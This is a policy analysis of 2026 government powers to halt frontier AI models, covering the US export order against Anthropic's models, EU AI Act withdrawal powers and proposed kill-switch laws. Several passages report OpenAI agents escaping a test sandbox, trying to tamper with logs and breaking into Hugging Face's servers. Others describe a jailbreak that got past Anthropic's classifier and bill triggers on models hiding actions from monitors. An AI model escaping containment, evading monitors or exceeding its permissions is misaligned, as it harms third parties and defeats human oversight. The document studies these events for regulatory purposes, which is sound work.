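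Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of Fable's answers might be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining to a foreign user how to build such software might qualify. This avoids the question of whether access is a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer or the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. A ban on all of them would make sense only as a precaution, on the view that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal argument still depends on the disputed facts.

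Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than this suggests, since both doubted that remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later essay could test the theory against the provisions Lutnick cited, which make the order look weaker. Commerce probably had a good argument for keeping the weights from foreign nationals but a poor one for barring ordinary foreign users from sending questions to Fable.

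Congress has considered closing the gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The bill would not be enough by itself, because it covers only technology that is already controlled. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. BIS would have to list the weights again or keep sending letters to individual companies.

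### The Legion lawsuit and free speech

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company said losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime.

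According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It also argued that the order broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. IEEPA lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but its Berman Amendment bars the president from using these powers to control "informational materials". Legion based its free-speech argument on this amendment, saying that Fable and its answers are such materials.

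Commerce relied on a different statute, however, which weakens this argument. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the export regulations lack the Berman Amendment's limit but have a parallel exception for widely disseminated software. The essay considers this exception a plausible way out for Anthropic. I doubt that it fits well with the company's best argument. If users never receive the model when they send it a prompt, Anthropic has sold a service to many people but has not disseminated the software to any of them.

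A First Amendment claim would not depend on which statute the government used. A court would have to decide whether the protected speech is the model's code, its answers, or the user's freedom to ask and to read. The law is unsettled even for computer code. In August, Blackman and Flores (2026) told the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that federal appeals courts are split over when the First Amendment covers code. They had a reason to stress the disagreement because they were asking the court to take their case, but they say the split is acknowledged.

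The government's natural defence is that it was restricting what a tool can do, not what people say with it. That defence works well for an order that only bars people from using a model to write exploits. It is less convincing when the order stops foreigners from using a general-purpose model to draft a letter or read about history, and in practice stops Americans too. A narrow halt order is therefore easier to defend in court and less disruptive.

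No judge will settle these points in Legion's case, because the company voluntarily dropped its claims days after Lutnick withdrew the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Legion had sued 11 days into the 18-day order. Anyone who challenges a short emergency order will face the same problem, since the government can lift the order before a judge rules and keep the power to issue another. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he had sued because of the precedent and asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

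### Did the order work as a halt?

The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, and the models were offline within hours. If Fable had been helping people attack hospitals or power stations, that speed would have been valuable, and requiring public comment or a court hearing first would have taken too long. But the department saved time by skipping steps that might have caught a mistake, such as review by other agencies or a written case for the company to answer.

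Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company had. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to fix the flaw and turned it down. Anthropic says it received only a verbal description of the problem, and called the order a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be true if officials described the jailbreak in general terms and the company thought it was too trivial to justify pulling a new product. If the government had issued a written finding with a deadline of a day or two, it would have been clear which side was being unreasonable. Anthropic might also have fixed the flaw without a shutdown, since it eventually trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

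The repair took up to two weeks, so the government could reasonably have wanted some restriction in the meantime. Instead of banning foreigners, it could have taken a milder step, such as telling Anthropic to send more security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while the company worked on the classifier. This would have annoyed programmers, who spend much of their time finding and fixing bugs, and the new classifier does block more harmless coding requests than the old one. But people could have kept using Fable for everything else.

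Nationality was a poor way to define who was dangerous. An American criminal could have exploited the same jailbreak, and R Street points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. The order also covered allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order was probably drafted this way because export law is about foreigners, so an official who uses it to deal with a safety flaw has to describe the flaw as a foreign threat. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' nationality and citizenship, so another order of this kind might not shut out Americans. It would still divide users by nationality, and anyone willing to lie or borrow an account could get round it.

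The order also left gaps that matter for safety. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models internally, and the order did not require anyone to stop training. A government worried about a model escaping its developer's control would have needed a different order.

Commerce also treated similar models differently. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report, yet the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials did put pressure on OpenAI two weeks later, before it launched its newest model, GPT-5.6. The company limited the model to government-approved partners at their request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order after launch.

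Anthropic's refusal to pull Fable might account for the difference, but so might the administration's existing fight with the company over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a California judge called the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. None of this proves that Commerce acted from spite, but the department could have answered that suspicion much better if it had published its criteria and tested rival models against them.

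Anthropic has proposed criteria of its own, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these questions. The company gains from a test that makes its own flaw look trivial, but the questions are sensible, and a regulator could ask them of every developer. Independent testers should do the scoring.

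The restart was the weakest part of the process. Lutnick imposed the controls "until further notice" without saying what Anthropic had to do to end them. In the talks, officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. That is reasonable only if the company knows what would satisfy them. Axios could not tell what had changed by June 26, when Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". A fair condition for restarting would have been a test in which the government showed Anthropic the jailbreak, Anthropic blocked it, and CAISI confirmed that the block held.

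The June 30 terms went well beyond fixing a classifier that had missed some requests that month. Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models and said it would give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continues work the company was already doing, and early testing is a good idea. But a company whose newest products are offline is not in a strong position to refuse, and other developers did not have to accept the same terms.

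Trump's executive order on voluntary review, signed ten days before the letter, also ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street argues that Lutnick then imposed mandatory licensing on Anthropic anyway. Kessler came close to admitting this in July. When a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that developers had now learned BIS could restrict a model if they ignored the voluntary process, according to S&P Global. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has since made a similar threat.

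Anthropic objected to the process the government used, not to the government's power to take models offline. In its June 12 statement, it asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

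## Which regulators can already order a model withdrawn?

The European Union already has a statutory process for taking a model off the market, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for in June. The AI Act, agreed in 2024, gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Commission could not use it until August 2, 2026, and four months later it had asked many questions but had not withdrawn any models. China and South Korea can also suspend AI services. American and British regulators have no power written for this purpose, so they would have to rely on laws about exports, consumer protection or personal data.

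### Evaluation, withdrawal and fines in the EU

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, checks whether they do, usually by asking for documents first.

If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of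 access that employees have. They can also make the provider turn off logging so that it cannot see what they are testing. The regulator would set the terms of this evaluation, whereas OpenAI set them when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, take mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Courts would probably still expect solid evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops further supply and recalling it gets back what customers already have, but the two have much the same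 effect for a hosted model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores an Article 93 request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 shares a weakness with Lutnick's order, in that it sets no test a developer must pass to return its model to the market. The Commission could fill that gap through the talks it may hold with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers during those talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

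### How quickly could the Commission act?

The ordinary procedure takes weeks at least. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine. It normally has at least 10 working days to comment before a restriction or withdrawal, under a product safety regulation that the AI Act applies to model providers. The Commission may skip this comment period when the matter is urgent.

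In emergencies, the July procedural rules also allow interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and have evidence that on first inspection points to a breach of the Act. The rules set no minimum notice, so in theory an order could come within hours. Interim measures would not help against a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule, so the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

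The interim power may also be open to challenge. The Commission created it in rules that cite two paragraphs of the Act as their legal basis, one on how to conduct evaluations and the other on safeguards in proceedings that may lead to a fine. A developer could argue that neither paragraph lets the Commission give itself a new power to stop sales. Courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. But filing a case does not suspend a decision, so the model would stay offline unless a judge lifted the order in the meantime.

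### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

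OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On November 6 it asked them how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been filing incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

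In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

This is slow, but it doesn't show that the emergency power would fail. OpenAI had already stopped the agents before the Commission's powers began, so nothing needed to be halted urgently. The reporting failures are more worrying, because even an official who can ban a model within hours has to find out that something is wrong. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

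The AI Office also has only about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says it needs more people and political backing, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The article also reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export controls in June, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. Europe's right to inspect a model is less useful when Washington can block access to it.

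The Commission also has to consider how President Trump will respond. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Recalling an American company's best model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine.

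National data protection authorities in the EU have been much bolder. In March 2023 Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. These orders show that a European regulator can get a hosted service switched off quickly. But they were based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and whether a model breaches privacy law is a poor guide to whether it can attack other computers.

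### Does the EU power reach a model in testing?

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Recital 97, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, excludes models that a developer uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. It also exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

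The Commission has been inconsistent about when the rules start to apply to a model. It told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until the model's retirement. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, and that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the rules do not cover research, testing or development at all.

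The Commission has a reasonable case for investigating. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not just a research model, and companies that sell advanced models in the EU must assess their risks. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more broadly that the Act could apply to internal use even before a release, because developers usually build the models they use internally into larger systems with tools and permissions.

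A right to investigate is different from a right to stop the tests, though. Withdrawal and recall apply to products on a market, so the Commission cannot withdraw a research model that was never on sale. An order to mitigate the risk would suit this case better. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators might cut models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI. But such an order needs an evaluation first, which takes time, and OpenAI could argue that the Act does not apply to its test computers in California.

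### The United States

American regulators have much more power to investigate and punish AI developers than to stop a model. The Commerce Department's export controls, which took Fable and Mythos offline in June, are the main exception.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is investigating leading AI developers. It can demand documents and testimony under the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. To show that a practice is unfair, it has to prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. That standard might cover a company that sells a model it knows to be dangerous, but it fits less easily when AI agents attack another business during a test.

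To halt a model quickly, the FTC would have to ask a federal judge for a temporary order. Judges can grant one within days, and the developer would normally get a hearing before any longer injunction. The agency's own orders come after a formal case or a settlement. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The FTC could therefore order a developer to delete a model, but the legal ground in that case was deception about personal data. The current investigation is not known to have halted any frontier model.

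The White House accord of September 29 gives nobody the power to halt a model. Its signatories accepted voluntary safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", as MeriTalk reported. A company that broke them would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. If it had misled customers about keeping them, the FTC might have a deception case, but penalizing the deception would not in itself make the model safe.

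Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named for his administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to submit recommendations. The Force is chartered to find ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That wording suggests more use of powers like export controls and gives the Force no shutdown power of its own. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

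Clayton has nevertheless talked like a regulator. The New York Times reported that, during tests, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. In describing this, he mentioned no law that would have compelled Anthropic to obey. He wants a system for reporting incidents promptly, and the Force is considering making reports mandatory.

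State laws also rely on disclosure, and neither California's nor New York's lets an official suspend a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, the closest the law came to a power to stop a model.

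### China, South Korea and Britain

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, expressly allow regulators to order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The measures also cover politically forbidden content, so regulators can use the same power for censorship as well as safety. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal models.

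Chinese officials often act against AI products. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Most of these were probably small products, so the campaign is weak evidence of how the regulator would treat a leading developer whose model got out of control.

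South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is a small sum for a large developer, and the EU can threaten a fine thousands of times larger.

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has skilled testers, but it depends on developers for access and cannot order them to do anything. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, in urgent cases with as little as 24 hours' notice. It issued a preliminary notice over Snap's chatbot, My AI, in 2023 and closed the case the next year without a ban. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that breaks online safety law. These two regulators' powers would not easily cover a model that hacks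 other companies from inside a developer's test environment.

### The powers compared

| Authority | Legal trigger | What it can stop | Does it reach internal use? | Court review | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | A model's availability in the EU | Disputed | Court of Justice of the EU | Information requests; no withdrawal or fine |
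| EU data protection authorities, GDPR | Unlawful use of personal data | The processing of that data, and in practice the service | Yes, if it involves personal data | National courts | Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive practice | The practice; some settlements require deletion of a model | Possibly, if it injures consumers | Federal courts, which must approve any quick halt | Investigation under way; no known halt of a frontier model |
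| US Commerce Department, export controls | Export of controlled technology | Access by foreign nationals | Only for foreign staff | No ruling yet | Two Anthropic models, for 18 days |
| California and New York, frontier laws | Failure to publish or report what the law requires | Nothing; the states can seek penalties | California requires reports on internal risks | State courts | No halt power; New York's law starts in January 2027 |
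| Chinese regulators, generative AI measures | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | A service offered to the public in China | No | Chinese administrative courts | Frequent action against AI products |
| South Korean science ministry, AI Basic Act | A violation of the Act | The conduct that breaks the Act | Unclear | South Korean administrative courts | No known suspension of a frontier model |
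| British data protection regulator | Unlawful use of personal data | The processing of that data | Yes, if it involves personal data | Tribunal and courts | Preliminary notice against Snap's chatbot; no ban |

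## What would a mandatory shutdown law do, and what limits would it need?

American officials have no power written specifically for shutting down dangerous AI models, but two proposals from 2026 would give them one. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary order a large developer to restrict a model or switch it off. A California report from November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a similar power for the state. Congress has not passed the bill, and the report is not binding. Either proposal would probably be better than stretching export law again, but the federal bill's wording may not cover either of the incidents its sponsors cite in its support.

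### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

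The revenue test is badly drafted. If it applies to each model separately, the Act would not cover the newest models until the year after they started earning money. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant the combined revenue from a company's large models, and a court would probably agree. Either way, the Act would not cover a developer that trains an expensive model and sells nothing.

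Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference (the computation by which a trained model produces its answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model to an earlier version, but would not have to require them. The rules are due 90 days after enactment, but the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until day 180.

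Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
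- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing for flaws in a system, conducted in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions.

The trigger is both too broad and too narrow. Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so a coding agent that hid a trivial mistake from a monitoring program could arguably qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The trigger is too narrow because the secretary has to wait until an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for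 letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in the part about technical capabilities, and the emergency power does not extend to it.

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and tell users how the order might affect them. Homeland Security checks compliance, visiting the site if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. A customer such as Legion, which lost access to Fable in June, could not use either procedure.

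The Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown, could face a penalty of up to $360 million. The bill has no rules on when an order ends or what a developer must do to restart its model.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a milder alternative, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would also require a shutdown mechanism but would leave control of it mainly with developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). That would be enough if the only danger were a developer that wants to stop its model and can't, but it would do nothing about a developer that could stop a profitable model and chooses not to.

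### California's plan

The proposal in California's report would let the state act earlier. Officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

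Al Bayan reports that the state could step in only when the developer fails or refuses to contain a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. A full shutdown would be the last resort. The new deadline for reporting incidents would be 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe might be imminent. SB 53 already sets a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

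The report proposes expanding SB 53's reporting duty, which covers little beyond deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. CalMatters says critics consider this too high a bar for incidents like this summer's hackings. SB 53 also prescribes no particular safety standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the new plan, the state would instead set minimum standards, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

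Newsom has changed his mind about much of this. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch and outside safety audits, saying the bill was not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to enact "real shutdown authority", Jefferson Public Radio reports. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

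### Would either trigger have worked in 2026?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face attack and the June dispute over Fable and Mythos. That claim is doubtful for the attack and almost certainly wrong for the jailbreak involved in the dispute.

OpenAI would surely be a covered company, and its agents' behaviour in July looks like a covered incident. They got onto the internet against the company's rules, tried to tamper with logs and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the agents were using forbidden means to pursue the goal it had set, a good score on a hacking test. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute took a similar view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, describing a system that "was directed to do something, and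 then did it". But this defence would probably fail, because the bill's examples of loss of control include disobeying the developer in a high-stakes setting and subverting a monitoring mechanism.

The exemption for testing gives OpenAI a better defence, because the agents were taking ExploitGym, which is a structured test in any ordinary sense. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exercise still counted as a test after the agents escaped the sandbox. The government could answer that red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that OpenAI no longer had one when its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The government's argument is stronger, because breaking into an uninvolved company was no part of the test. Even so, the law should be clear enough that officials do not have to argue during an emergency about whether it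 applies.

The bill fits the less harmful escape in May better. Those agents got onto the internet during training runs, and it isn't obvious that training counts as testing. An OpenAI team noticed around May 26, so if the escape was a covered incident, the company's report would have been due by about June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. That report could have made a real difference, but an emergency order in July would have made very little, because OpenAI was already stopping the runs by the time anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

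Testing needs some protection because developers try to provoke bad behaviour in models before release, and they would test less if every failure could lead to a shutdown. Much of the evidence that models resist being switched off comes from such tests. The sponsors could fix the problem and still protect testing by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

California's trigger would have been easier to meet in July. Agents that had escaped their sandbox twice and were attacking another company posed at least a plausible risk of loss of human control, even though the damage was far below state law's threshold for a catastrophe. But the state could have acted only if OpenAI had failed to act. The strongest case that it had failed would have been in the week after June 27, when staff knew about the escape and let the run continue, but someone would have had to tell the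 state in time.

The June jailbreak falls outside the federal bill. Nobody died, and Fable did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors. It answered prompts from Amazon's researchers. The government might argue that Fable disobeyed Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, but the model was pursuing the researchers' goal, not one of its own. The researchers were also doing adversarial testing for flaws, so the exemption for testing might apply. The secretary could not add such cases by regulation, because the annual updates cover which companies and systems fall under the Act, not what counts as an incident.

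By the administration's account of June, Anthropic refused to pull the model, which would meet one of the California plan's two conditions. The other, compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, probably would not be met if a weaker model could reproduce the demonstration, as Anthropic reported. That seems the right result on the public evidence. If testers had instead found a universal jailbreak that helped people spread a dangerous pathogen, California could act. The homeland security secretary still could not, because the federal bill mostly covers models that act against their developers' instructions and does very little about models that people misuse.

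### Could Washington override California?

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. A president's executive order cannot override state law unless a statute or the Constitution gives him that power. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force must persuade judges that each law is invalid.

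The Kill Switch Act would leave a California power to halt AI models mostly intact because it contains no general preemption clause, though it does override state open-records laws for the information companies submit. California and the federal government could still clash if federal officials wanted a model to keep running. California cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so it would have trouble cutting off a model the Pentagon was using, even if it could stop sales to the public.

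Even without a federal statute, a developer could argue that one state has no right to switch off a nationwide service. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that ban applied only to pork sold in California. A state order that forced a worldwide shutdown would be more vulnerable to this challenge, which is another reason to limit such orders to the least restrictive measure.

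Congress is the greater threat to the state's plan. In 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The government's stated goal is still a federal framework that can preempt state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AI Law Wiki's *California Executive Order N 5 26 AI Procurement 2026* reports that the White House's March 2026 plan proposed preempting "onerous" state laws.

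In June OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Neither of those laws contains a halt power. If Congress copied them and barred states from going further, California could not adopt its plan, and the federal government would be left with only export controls. Congress should let states keep emergency powers until a federal emergency power is working.

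The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it defines a frontier developer as any business that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition is an advantage over the Kill Switch Act because a company could not avoid it by having no customers.

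Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework, and by September 20 The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described the Kill Switch Act as stalled. Some Senate Republicans oppose such bills, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 in the California Senate and won a House seat in November, is a likely supporter in the new Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

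### The case against a kill switch

Thierer thinks a mandatory kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack, and he especially worries about government control over a technology that people use to communicate. The bill gives him some grounds for concern, because companies would have to be able to suspend any account or "use pattern" that the secretary links to a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could order such suspensions. An official might use such an order to silence critics, although it would have to be proportionate to the incident.

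Even without a shutdown law, the government can misuse its power over AI models, because no coherent legal framework governs when it may act or by what standard, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of Rozenshtein's argument. A statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but only if officials had to use it. The Kill Switch Act leaves the government's export-control powers unchanged, so an administration that disliked the new safeguards could avoid them by sending another "is informed" letter. When Congress creates the shutdown power, it should also forbid the use of export controls for domestic safety failures.

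Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop trying. This happens with some regulation, but it is a weak objection to a duty this narrow. A law that requires working brakes does not stop a carmaker from adding airbags. The Act also does not shield compliant companies from lawsuits, so they would still have a reason to do more. The objection would be stronger if the law prescribed a detailed shutdown method, since engineers might then keep using it after it became outdated.

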